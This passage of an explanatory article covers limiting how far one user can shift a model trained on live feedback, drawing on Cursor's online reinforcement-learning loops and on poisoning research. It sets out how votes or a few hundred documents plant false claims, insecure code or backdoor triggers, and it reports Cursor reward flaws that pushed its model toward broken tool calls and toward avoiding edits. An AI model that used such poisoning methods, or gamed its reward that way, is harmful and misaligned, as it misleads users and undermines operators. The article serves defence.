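# Limiting how much any one user can shift a model that keeps learning after deployment

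## How deployed models learn from their users

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Most of the adjusting happens before release, but some companies continue afterwards, using what people click, accept, rate, correct or type as new examples. A deployed model that is repeatedly adjusted in this way is a *continually updated model*. Recommendation feeds and spam filters have worked like this for years, and a few products that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do too.

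When a deployed model learns from its users, each user slightly affects what every other user gets. This is usually intended, but someone who wants a shopping site to push a certain product, or a coding assistant to favour a certain library, can supply *poisoned feedback*: ratings, text or behaviour meant to change what the model learns. Operators cannot always tell poisoned data from honest data, but they can limit how far any one person's data may change the model, whatever the data contain. This upper limit is called an *influence cap*, and the protection it can provide depends on the rest of the system.

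### From a keystroke to a new version

The maker of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has described two models that it trains on live use. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with two colleagues, puts the traffic at over 400 million requests a day and explains how acceptances become training data. The "RL" is reinforcement learning, a method that attaches a number, the reward, to each thing a model does and then makes high-reward actions more likely. In the post's simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

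0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training for a higher average reward therefore yields a model that displays a suggestion only when acceptance is likely enough. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

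Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks on request by opening files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor keeps training the model on user data. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from these interactions, distils them into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the numbers in the model. It then runs the new version, or checkpoint, through suites of tests, including its own benchmark of coding tasks, in case the model has become unexpectedly worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and people's reactions to it supply the data for the next round. One round takes about five hours. Each round in which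 new user data changes the shared model is an *update*.

The updates are frequent because the mathematics of this kind of learning assumes that the data came from the model being adjusted, and after each adjustment the old data describe an earlier version. Tab's loop was even faster in 2025, taking one and a half to two hours.

Companies mostly keep secret how they turn user behaviour into reward. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward but said that the live training loop looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. The gains were modest in a comparison between groups of users. Edits by the updated Composer 1.5 survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues call the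 objective noisy and say that progress needs large batches of data.

Cursor reports two mishaps that show how much depends on the way user interactions are translated into rewards. It at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, training pushed the model towards issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, because part of the reward came from the edits the model made, training favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until engineers noticed and altered the reward. Neither mishap involved an attack, but a flaw in how Cursor scored ordinary use was enough to shift the shared model's behaviour, and a user who found such a flaw could exploit it deliberately.

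Live learning is also only the last stage of Composer's training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long phase of further training on code, then large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions. According to Cassano, live learning can improve a good model but cannot create one, because nobody gives feedback on a model too poor to use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, added that in simulation a trainer can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A live user gives one reaction to one attempt, so the trainer has no other attempt at the same task to check that user's verdict against.

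### Weights, gradients and the average over users

A model's *weights* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Together they hold what the model has learned. The model Cursor built Composer 2 on has 1.04 trillion weights, too many for engineers to set by hand, so training uses the *gradient*. This is a list with one entry per weight, giving the direction and rate at which the average reward would change if that weight moved slightly. Moving every weight a small step in the direction its entry indicates should raise the average reward a little.

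For Tab, Jain gives the formula:

gradient = average of [ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *s* is the situation (the state of the user's code), *a* is the suggestion displayed, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gave to that suggestion, and *R* is the reward. The term ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that would make the same suggestion more likely next time. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. A user trying to manipulate the model decides whether to accept the suggestion and strongly influences *s*, because the code is their own, but the model chooses *a*.

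Averaging changes over many users dilutes each user's influence, but even in a large crowd, one user can reverse the result by proposing a large enough change. Suppose that 1,000 users each propose a change to a single weight. If 999 of them propose +0.01 and the last proposes −10, the sum is 9.99 − 10 = −0.01, and the average is −0.00001. The last user has cancelled out the other 999 and made the overall change slightly negative.

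*Per-user influence* is the name for what happened there: how much the shared model would differ if one user's data were removed or replaced. For one update by plain averaging it has a simple form. Write *g* for the user's proposed change, *m* for the mean of everybody else's, *n* for the number of users including this one, and η for the step size, the factor by which the trainer scales the average before applying it. Removing the user then alters the updated weights by

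η (*g* − *m*) / *n*.

A user's influence grows with the distance between their proposal and everyone else's, and shrinks as the number of users grows. In the example, the extreme user's influence is η × (−10.01)/1,000. The average proposal was practically zero with that user included and would have been +0.01 without them.

The formula assumes that each user counts once. If the average is over records instead, users who supply more records count for more. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour window. If Cursor trained on all of them equally (the company has not published its sampling rule), a busy programmer with 3,000 requests in the window would supply about one record in 11,000, while a script sending 46 requests a second would supply one in 100.

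Each user has more influence when a model learns from fewer people. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. In a firm with 50 developers, each would make up 2% of the average even if all of them contributed equally. They describe using large batches and pre-release tests but mention no limit on what one account may contribute, though Cursor may have one.

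A user's influence on one update also carries into later ones, because the next update starts from the altered weights and other users are by then reacting to the altered model.

### Changes that reach everyone and changes that reach one person

Much of what looks like learning in a chatbot does not change the shared weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes the usual arrangement, in which a leading chatbot's weights stay frozen after deployment and praising the model in a conversation does not change them. The chatbot may seem to remember a user because the company stores notes from earlier chats in a separate database, and the system retrieves them when they are relevant. A user who fills that database with falsehoods makes the answers worse only for their own account, and does not affect the shared model unless someone later trains it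 on the chats.

Changes to weights can also be private. One common technique freezes the main model and adds a small set of extra weights. If an operator trains a separate set for each customer, what it learns from one customer doesn't affect the others. Whether one user can affect others therefore depends mainly on who receives the altered model, and less on whether any weights changed. Recommenders both adapt to each user and use that user's behavior to decide what others see. After someone watches two hiking videos, their feed may fill with more because of their own history, while the same two viewings also go into the data from which the service learns what to show others.

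Tay is the best-known story of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is unclear whether they changed the model that other users shared. Microsoft launched the bot on Twitter in March 2016 and apologized within days in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). In it, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that within 24 hours "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had led Tay to tweet "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images", and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that the bot then added the phrases to its own vocabulary. If so, a few people changed what everyone else received, but if Tay merely echoed the phrases, the shared model did not change. On the facts Microsoft released, Tay may have been this much simpler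 failure, although people often cite it as proof that learning from the public is dangerous.

### Which products learn this way

Many older systems also learn from their users. *How AI is already being poisoned against you*, a 2020 article by the Finnish security company F-Secure, lists recommenders, spam filters and fraud detectors among the systems that companies continually retrain on users' actions. When people mark messages as junk, they give a spam filter its labels, the right answers it learns from. A shopping site learns from the sequence in which people view products, and F-Secure says someone could make it recommend product B to people who look at product A by viewing A and then B many times. Video feeds are updated more often. HackerNoon's *How TikTok-Style Feeds Learn What You Want in Minutes*, which draws on research papers by the companies concerned, reports that updating TikTok's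 models every few hours made its recommendations measurably more relevant.

Phone keyboards learn from their users by a method that recurs in research on limiting any one user's influence. In Google's Gboard, each phone uses what its owner has typed to compute a proposed change to the model's weights. The phone sends this change, but not the text, to a server that averages the changes from many phones. Each person's contribution therefore arrives as a single change whose size is easy to measure and limit.

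Large language models have mostly not kept learning from their users after release. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. User feedback, including poisoned ratings, can still enter the training data for such a model, but the operator has weeks to inspect it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes on AI, complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that the laboratories throw away the data from deployment, which he considers the most valuable they have.

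That began to change in 2026, though unevenly. The clearest case besides Cursor is a tool that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily reinforcement-learning updates, with click-through rates as the reward, raised the share of suggestions that people clicked throughout a ten-day trial. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a less direct method for a chat model in public use. The developers trained separate models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, then used the predictions to select responses for further training. Users of such a product influence the chat model only through the predictors, so a cap on their influence at one stage has to account for the other.

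The kinds of user feedback that models can learn from are also expanding. Clicks are scarce in a chat window, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) investigates mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a Princeton University research framework in which every reply becomes training material. The framework treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, and a remark such as "You should have checked the file first" also indicates what the model should have done. The weights change while the model keeps answering other requests. Free-text feedback of this kind lets both honest and dishonest users steer the model more precisely than a thumbs-up does.

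Other announcements leave it unclear whether user data changes a model's weights. Elon Musk said in February 2026 that Grok 4.2, his company's chatbot, was "able to learn rapidly" and would improve every week, and asked for critical feedback, according to LatestLY's *Grok 4.2 Release Candidate Public Beta Now Available* (2026). Musk's post did not say that user data alters the weights, and ordinary engineering could also produce weekly improvements. Ronak Malde, the founder of Trajectory, a startup that sells continual learning to other firms, describes the state of the art as "pseudo-continual learning" in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk. Malde uses the term because data arrives through use, but training still runs in offline batches.

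Cursor may have changed or dropped its original loop for learning from users by the end of 2026. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and on 30 November the editor became Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, a post on a newer model, describes curated data and a wide range of practice tasks but does not mention learning from live users.

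*Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a September 2026 survey in the Gradient Flow newsletter, counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. According to the survey, most continual learning introduced so far consists of memory and revised instructions, which a person can inspect and reverse. Routine weight updates are arriving more slowly, partly because of the risk of poisoning and the difficulty of rolling back a bad update.

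Rolling back a poisoned model is hard, according to F-Secure's article, because the operator has to notice the manipulation, work out which past records were malicious, take a version of the model from before the attack, and retrain it on all later records except the malicious ones. Large sites face attacks almost constantly, so in practice they leave the poisoned model as it is. F-Secure concludes that operators should detect bad data before the next update. A cap on per-user influence also acts before the update, and it does not require the operator to recognise which data are bad.

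## Setting the limit: whose influence, over what, and how much

Before choosing a method, an operator has to decide what the influence cap should prevent. This means specifying who counts as one user, what a hostile user can do, which changes to the model would be harmful, and how many hostile users the system must withstand. Security engineers call this description a *threat model*, and without one nobody can test a promise that "no user can move the model much." *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The operator also has to choose a unit and a number for the limit.

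Suppose the operator of a chat assistant updates it once a day from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On an ordinary day, 100,000 users give an average of 5 ratings each, 500,000 in total, and the most active user gives 500. Without a cap, that one user supplies 0.1% of the day's ratings, a hundred times the average user's share. Even that small share may be enough to plant a false claim in the model.

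### Who counts as one user

The smallest unit is the record, here one rating. A guarantee about single records is *item-level*, and a guarantee about everything one user contributes is *user-level*. Suppose the operator can show that no single rating changes the assistant's chance of recommending a certain product by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the effects add up, the heaviest user can still shift that chance by up to 5 points, which is 500 times as much.

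Records also differ in size. Anthropic says in its summary of a poisoning study that an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could simply make the page bigger. Free-text feedback has the same weakness, since one message can be as long as the input box allows.

Operators usually set the limit per account, because their logs record accounts. A person with ten accounts then gets ten times the limit, so the limit restrains people only to the extent that extra accounts are hard to get. Sometimes even a limit per person is too narrow. If a company tells its 200 employees to praise its product, they supply about 1,000 ratings a day at the average rate, twice as many as the heaviest user, even though each employee has only one account. The operator could treat the company as one user, but that would also reduce the influence of honest people who share an employer. A per-account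 limit is reasonable against lone pranksters, but paid promotion may call for a limit on organisations.

### What the attacker controls

Many chatbots learn from people's judgements of their answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Studies of poisoning attacks on RLHF differ widely in what they assume the attacker can do. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker can only flip the preferences recorded in an existing set of comparisons between answers. A chatbot user can do more, because they choose the prompt as well as the rating and can use every rating on the same subject. A contractor who writes training examples also controls the answers.

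Some systems also treat a user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found such feedback in more than half of the messages users sent later in long conversations. Praise was not a reliable sign of a good answer, since some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. These users may not have wanted to change the model for anyone else, but training on their praise would do so.

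Users also choose when to give ratings. The heaviest user can give 500 today, or 5 a day for 100 days and look like everybody else. Outsiders rarely know how an operator turns ratings into reward, but they can test the model after each update to see what worked, and Cursor's five-hour rounds would allow several tests a day. A cautious operator therefore assumes the attacker will work out the method and chooses a limit that holds even then.

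### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and IBM Research, showed that a user can plant false claims in a model just by writing prompts and voting on the answers, even though the model writes everything it later learns from. In outline, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. Training on that vote makes the false statement more likely, including in conversations that don't mention the random choice.

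The attack depends on this randomness. If the model never produced the falsehood, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training could hardly make the falsehood more likely. In trials, the request produced the false statement 68% of the time with Zephyr, the study's main model, 47% with a Qwen model, and 43% with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers tested only this first step on GPT-5 and did not train it on the votes.

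In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public collection. They mostly used KTO, a training method that uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. One of the false claims was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Before training, Zephyr chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the poisoned prompts. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97%.

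| False content | Kind of test | Poisoned examples | Poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) |
| Financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% without poison) |
| Financial news | Multiple choice | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73% (34% without poison) |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
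| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animal or financial news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Model kept to its original answers |
| Preliminary large test | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

The financial claims were plausible but false headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Zephyr already agreed with them 34% of the time, because small models tend to guess at vague questions about markets. Mixing 100 poisoned examples into 10,000 clean ones raised that rate by 39 percentage points. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same throughout, so an operator who checked the new version only with such a test would have missed the problem.

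The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it does in normal chatbot use. Choosing a falsehood from two options takes a smaller shift in the model than producing it in an open-ended answer. Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of open-ended tests, the poisoned model wrote programs that don't check a website's identity. The model could already write such code, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact that contradicts what the model has learned.

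Results also depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which a person prefers one to the other. Hillel and colleagues call its results comparable to those of KTO, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited success with DPO. In its tests, poisoning 10% of the pairs to make models express hostility to AI worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another.

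These experiments simulated a service's feedback log rather than attacking a live one. They show that votes can plant specific false claims and bad habits, but in most of them the attacker supplied a tenth of all the training data, which no single user of a large product does. In the test with 10,000 clean examples, the attacker supplied about 1%, which is closer to real use. The chat assistant's heaviest user supplies only a tenth of that share, but gives 500 ratings a day, five times the 100 that worked. So whether this user is dangerous depends on whether the share or the number of ratings matters more.

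### Why a bigger crowd may not help

Much larger experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this case, a rare phrase triggered gibberish. The backdoor never worked with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

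Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is closer to what happens in an update, and the pattern held there too. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German on seeing a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, they planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and fitted a formula to the results:

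success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*c*)

Here *n* is the size of the training set and *c* is the number of poisoned examples in it. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives *c* ≈ 30 when *n* is 1,000 and *c* ≈ 34 when *n* is 100,000, so an attacker needs about four more poisoned examples when the training set is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the raw data also clearly show that *c* depends only weakly on *n*.

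This seems to contradict the arithmetic of averaging, in which a user's influence shrinks as the number of users grows. The difference lies in how training uses the data. Trainers seldom average a whole dataset into one step. They split it into batches of a fixed size *B* and take one step of size η for each batch. A poisoned example that pushes the weights with strength *g* in some direction then moves them by η*g*/*B*, however many other batches there are. If *c* poisoned examples all push in the same direction, and the honest examples push in unrelated ones, the total push towards the attacker's goal is roughly

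η × *c* × *g* / *B*.

The size of the dataset does not appear, because more honest data adds steps without making each one smaller. This is a simplification, since the push weakens as the model learns and many training programs rescale their steps. Still, it explains why the number of poisoned examples can matter so much more than their share of the data, and Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their own result. An operator can bring back some of the dilution by using larger batches at the same step size, and smaller steps help too. In the German experiment, cutting the step size to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

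Honest data does protect the model when it contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues found that 100 examples of the correct behaviour, answering German questions in English, cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Unrelated clean data also weakened a backdoor, but much more slowly, and in one test it took about 100,000 examples to bring the success rate close to zero. An operator who doesn't know what the attacker has planted can't write the corrections, and if the model is continually updated, the attacker can keep adding poison while the clean data weakens it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise found that clean data can weaken an attack, but only if the defender has enough data they can trust. An operator can't count feedback from unknown users as trusted data.

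Honest data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then sounded like someone from the 19th century in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. After the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use today, the figure rose to 71.9%. According to the researchers, the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the old-fashioned style goes with birds or with Michael, and the honest examples link it to Michael because other users' questions about birds get modern answers. The effect requires a trigger that is missing from the honest data and enough poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, a second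 model adopted the old style only 7.7% of the time.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs also depends on the behaviour it is meant to cause. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a rare string appeared in its input. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times what the gibberish attack needed, the agent did so on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20%. An operator therefore has to measure how much poisoned data it takes to cause each harm that matters for the product, and can't base a policy on a safe number from one study.

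Getting the poison into the training data is often the harder part, but it is easier for users of a product trained on their feedback. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who post comments on public websites in the hope that a future model will learn from them. It estimates a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a given page ends up in the training data. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take more than 190,000 attempts. The chat assistant's operator, by contrast, collects users' ratings for training.

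### One false belief or general damage

Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a model to make particular claims or recommendations from those who want to make it worse overall. This matters for the limit because the evidence that dilution fails comes from targeted attacks. When the harm is a general loss of quality, the share of bad data matters a great deal.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on data with a share ε of poison. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the share:

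damage ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

In the simplest theory, the exponent *a* is 2. A small share of poison, ε, shifts the weights in proportion to ε. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where the loss is almost flat, so a small shift in the weights does damage proportional to the square of that shift. Cutting the share of poison from 1% to 0.1% would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The exponents in the experiments were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples in the data can push the exponent below 2, so that small shares do more damage than the simple theory predicts.

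By this measure, the heaviest user, who gives 0.1% of the ratings, poses little threat to the assistant's overall quality. But if all 500 of those ratings favoured one false claim, they could seriously distort what the assistant tells people about that subject while barely changing its average score over thousands of unrelated test questions. A limit meant to stop targeted attacks therefore has to restrict how much a user can change the answers on the targeted subject.

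The limit also has to apply to the model's answers, not only to its weights. Mathematical guarantees often limit how far one user can move the weights, because that is easier to prove. But if a model is almost undecided between two answers, a tiny change in its weights can change which one it gives.

### How many users, and for how long

The remaining choice is *k*, the number of hostile users that the system must withstand at once. For targeted attacks, both *k* and the limit on each user's contribution should be absolute counts rather than percentages. Someone who can recruit 20 friends can recruit them whether the service has 100,000 users or 10 million. Similarly, a rule that nobody may supply more than 0.1% of the ratings allows each user 500 a day in the example. Once the service has grown tenfold, the same rule allows 5,000, although the number of ratings needed to plant a false claim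 may hardly have changed.

A limit for one user implies a limit for several. If one user can shift some measured behaviour by at most *s*, whatever the other users supply, then replacing the data of *k* users one at a time shifts it by at most *s* per replacement and *k* × *s* in total. The condition about the other users is essential, because a limit that holds only while everyone else is honest gives no protection against two attackers who work together.

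The limit also needs a time period. The heaviest user can give 100 poisoned ratings in a fifth of a day. An average user, who gives 5 ratings a day, would need 20 days to give that many, and twenty average users would need one day. For the chat assistant, a complete limit might say that over any 30 days, no 20 accounts acting together can raise the share of answers that endorse a false claim of their choice by more than 2 percentage points. By the *k* × *s* rule, holding each account to 0.1 points over the same 30 days is enough. An outsider could test the operator's claim to meet this limit and might find it false.

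Ignoring all feedback would meet any limit, but the model would learn nothing from honest users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real conversations in which users had complained about an answer and asked models to improve it. A large model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when it could read the feedback and 70% when it could not, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. Other models were poor at recognising these improvements. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An operator who discards most feedback, or lets another model decide what to keep, may lose corrections that only users can supply.

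## Capping what each user adds to an update

The most direct way to limit a user's influence is to group the training data by user and shrink any contribution above a fixed size before combining it with the rest. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) developed this procedure in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* for a model that predicts the next word, with phone keyboards in mind. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, but on a central server, as a chat assistant's operator would. Both groups wanted to protect privacy and added random noise after capping the contributions, but the caps limit influence even without noise.

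### The procedure

One update of the chat assistant would run as follows:

1. Group the day's ratings by account.
2. Keep at most *b* ratings from each account, chosen at random.
3. Compute the gradient for each remaining rating, and average each account's gradients into one proposed change, *g*.
4. Measure the length of *g*. If it exceeds a threshold *C*, scale *g* down until its length is exactly *C*. This step is *clipping*.
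5. Add up the clipped changes from all accounts and divide by *N*, a number of users fixed in advance.

The length of a change, written ‖*g*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it measures the movement of all the weights together. With η as the step size, the formulas are:

clip(*g*, *C*) = *g* × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖)

change in the weights = η × [clip(*g*₁, *C*) + clip(*g*₂, *C*) + …] / *N*

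Clipping shortens a change but keeps its direction. In the earlier example, one user cancelled out 999 others by proposing −10 for a single weight. With *C* = 1, that proposal counts as −1, and the average is +0.00899, close to the +0.01 the others proposed.

Each account adds a change of length at most *C* to the sum, so removing one account moves the updated weights by at most η*C*/*N*. Replacing its data moves them by at most 2η*C*/*N*, because its change can go from length *C* in one direction to length *C* in the opposite direction. Neither bound depends on what other users send, so the operator can multiply either one by the number of attackers to bound their combined effect.

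The fixed denominator gives a tighter limit on each account's influence. If the operator divided by the number of accounts that took part, removing one account would also give every other account slightly more weight. The influence would then be η(*g* − *m*)/*n*, as in plain averaging, and its size would be 2η*C*/*n* when *g* and the others' mean *m* both have length *C* and point in opposite directions. McMahan and colleagues proved a similar doubling for a varying denominator, and found that a model trained with the fixed one learned just as well.

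They also gave less weight to accounts with little data. With *b* = 5, an account with one rating would count a fifth as much as an account with five. If records differ in length, the operator should count words instead of records. McMahan and colleagues used 1,600 tokens from each of 763,430 Reddit users.

### Clip the user, not the example

A common alternative is to clip the gradient of each example separately and then average over examples. This limits each rating's effect, but a user who sends *m* ratings that push the same way can still contribute as much as *m* × *C* to the sum. With *C* = 1, a step size of 1 and 500,000 ratings, the heaviest user's 500 ratings can move the weights by 500/500,000 = 0.001. Clipping that user's combined change instead limits the movement to 1/100,000 = 0.00001, a hundredth as much.

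Clipping each example also caps a user's contribution if the operator first limits the number of examples per user. Five ratings of length 1, divided by 500,000, again give 0.00001. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on company emails and book summaries. Clipping per user gave slightly better models in most settings and was less sensitive to the choice of *C*, because an average over several examples varies less than a single example. It also lets each training step draw a new sample of a user's data, whereas limiting the examples beforehand permanently discards the rest. However, an operator can limit the number of examples by filtering the data, with few changes to the training software.

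### What 20 accounts can still do

With *b* = 5, the assistant's heaviest user goes from 500 ratings to 5, or from 0.1% to 0.001% of the day's original 500,000. That user's share of the remaining ratings is somewhat higher than 0.001%, because other active users lose ratings too. With *C* = 1, a step size of 1 and *N* = 100,000, removing any one user changes the weights by at most 0.00001.

That figure assumes the update is one plain step over all users. If the operator splits the day into 100 batches of 1,000 users and keeps the same step size, each user can move the weights by 0.001 in their own batch. Many training programs also rescale the step for each weight after averaging, which can enlarge a clipped change. The operator therefore has to calculate the bound for the step the program actually takes.

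Twenty accounts at the cap can still supply 100 ratings in total. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant false financial headlines. That experiment didn't clip each user's contribution, so its examples may have changed the model more than these ratings could. Together, the 20 accounts can move the weights by 0.0002.

How much a movement of 0.0002 changes the model's answers depends on how steeply they respond to movement in the attackers' chosen direction. If the model endorses a false claim half the time, the claim's log-odds are zero. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model endorses the claim to the chance that it doesn't.) If the log-odds rise by 1,000 for each unit of movement (an invented figure), the 20 accounts add 0.2, and the model endorses the claim 55% of the time. That single update breaks the operator's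 limit for 20 accounts, which is 2 percentage points in 30 days. If the log-odds rise by only 10 per unit, the same accounts raise the endorsement rate by 0.05 percentage points. The caps are identical in both cases, so an operator who knows only *C* and *N* can't tell whether the limit on answers holds.

### Choosing the limits

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, suggests first limiting each user to the median number of examples per user, then tuning that limit. The median can be very low. In Chua and colleagues' dataset of emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender wrote 2 emails, the average was 13.2, and one sender wrote 5,049, or 2.1% of the collection. A limit of 2 would keep at most 15% of the emails. Without privacy noise, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.0 with a limit of 2, 19.9 with 5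 and 19.5 with 10. A limit of 5, well below the average, therefore avoided most of the loss in prediction quality.

Limits of this kind can also improve a product that nobody is attacking. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube chose videos for its users. The blogger hardikp (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, drew several lessons from the paper. One is that taking a fixed number of training examples per user improved live results, because a small group of very active viewers no longer dominated the training.

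The threshold *C* is harder to choose because the size of a normal change depends on the model, the data and the stage of training. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, selected fixed thresholds from 0.22 to 135 for their six tasks. They proposed letting the threshold follow the users. After each round, the server computes the fraction *f* of users whose change was no longer than *C*, and sets

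new *C* = *C* × exp[−0.2 × (*f* − 0.5)].

If 70% of users are under the threshold *C*, it falls by about 4%. If everyone is over it, it rises by about 10%. Over time, *C* settles near the median length of users' changes. On five of the six tasks, adjusting *C* this way worked as well as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. Attackers can try to raise *C* by sending long changes, but 20 accounts out of 100,000 shift *f*, the fraction of users under the threshold, by only 0.0002.

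Robustness experiments also favour setting the limit close to the median length. In *RoFL* (2021), no attack succeeded when the limit was 1.5 times the median. Targeted attacks had considerable success at 15 times the median, and attacks on general quality began to work at about 30 times. But a limit that is too tight interferes with learning.

No single rule gives the best cap for every product. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, showed that when the operator also adds privacy noise, no fixed quantile, including the median, is always the best cap. In tests on handwritten digits with 15 participants, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) found that the best fixed threshold depended on how much honest participants' data differed and which attack they faced, neither of which an operator controls.

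### What honest users lose

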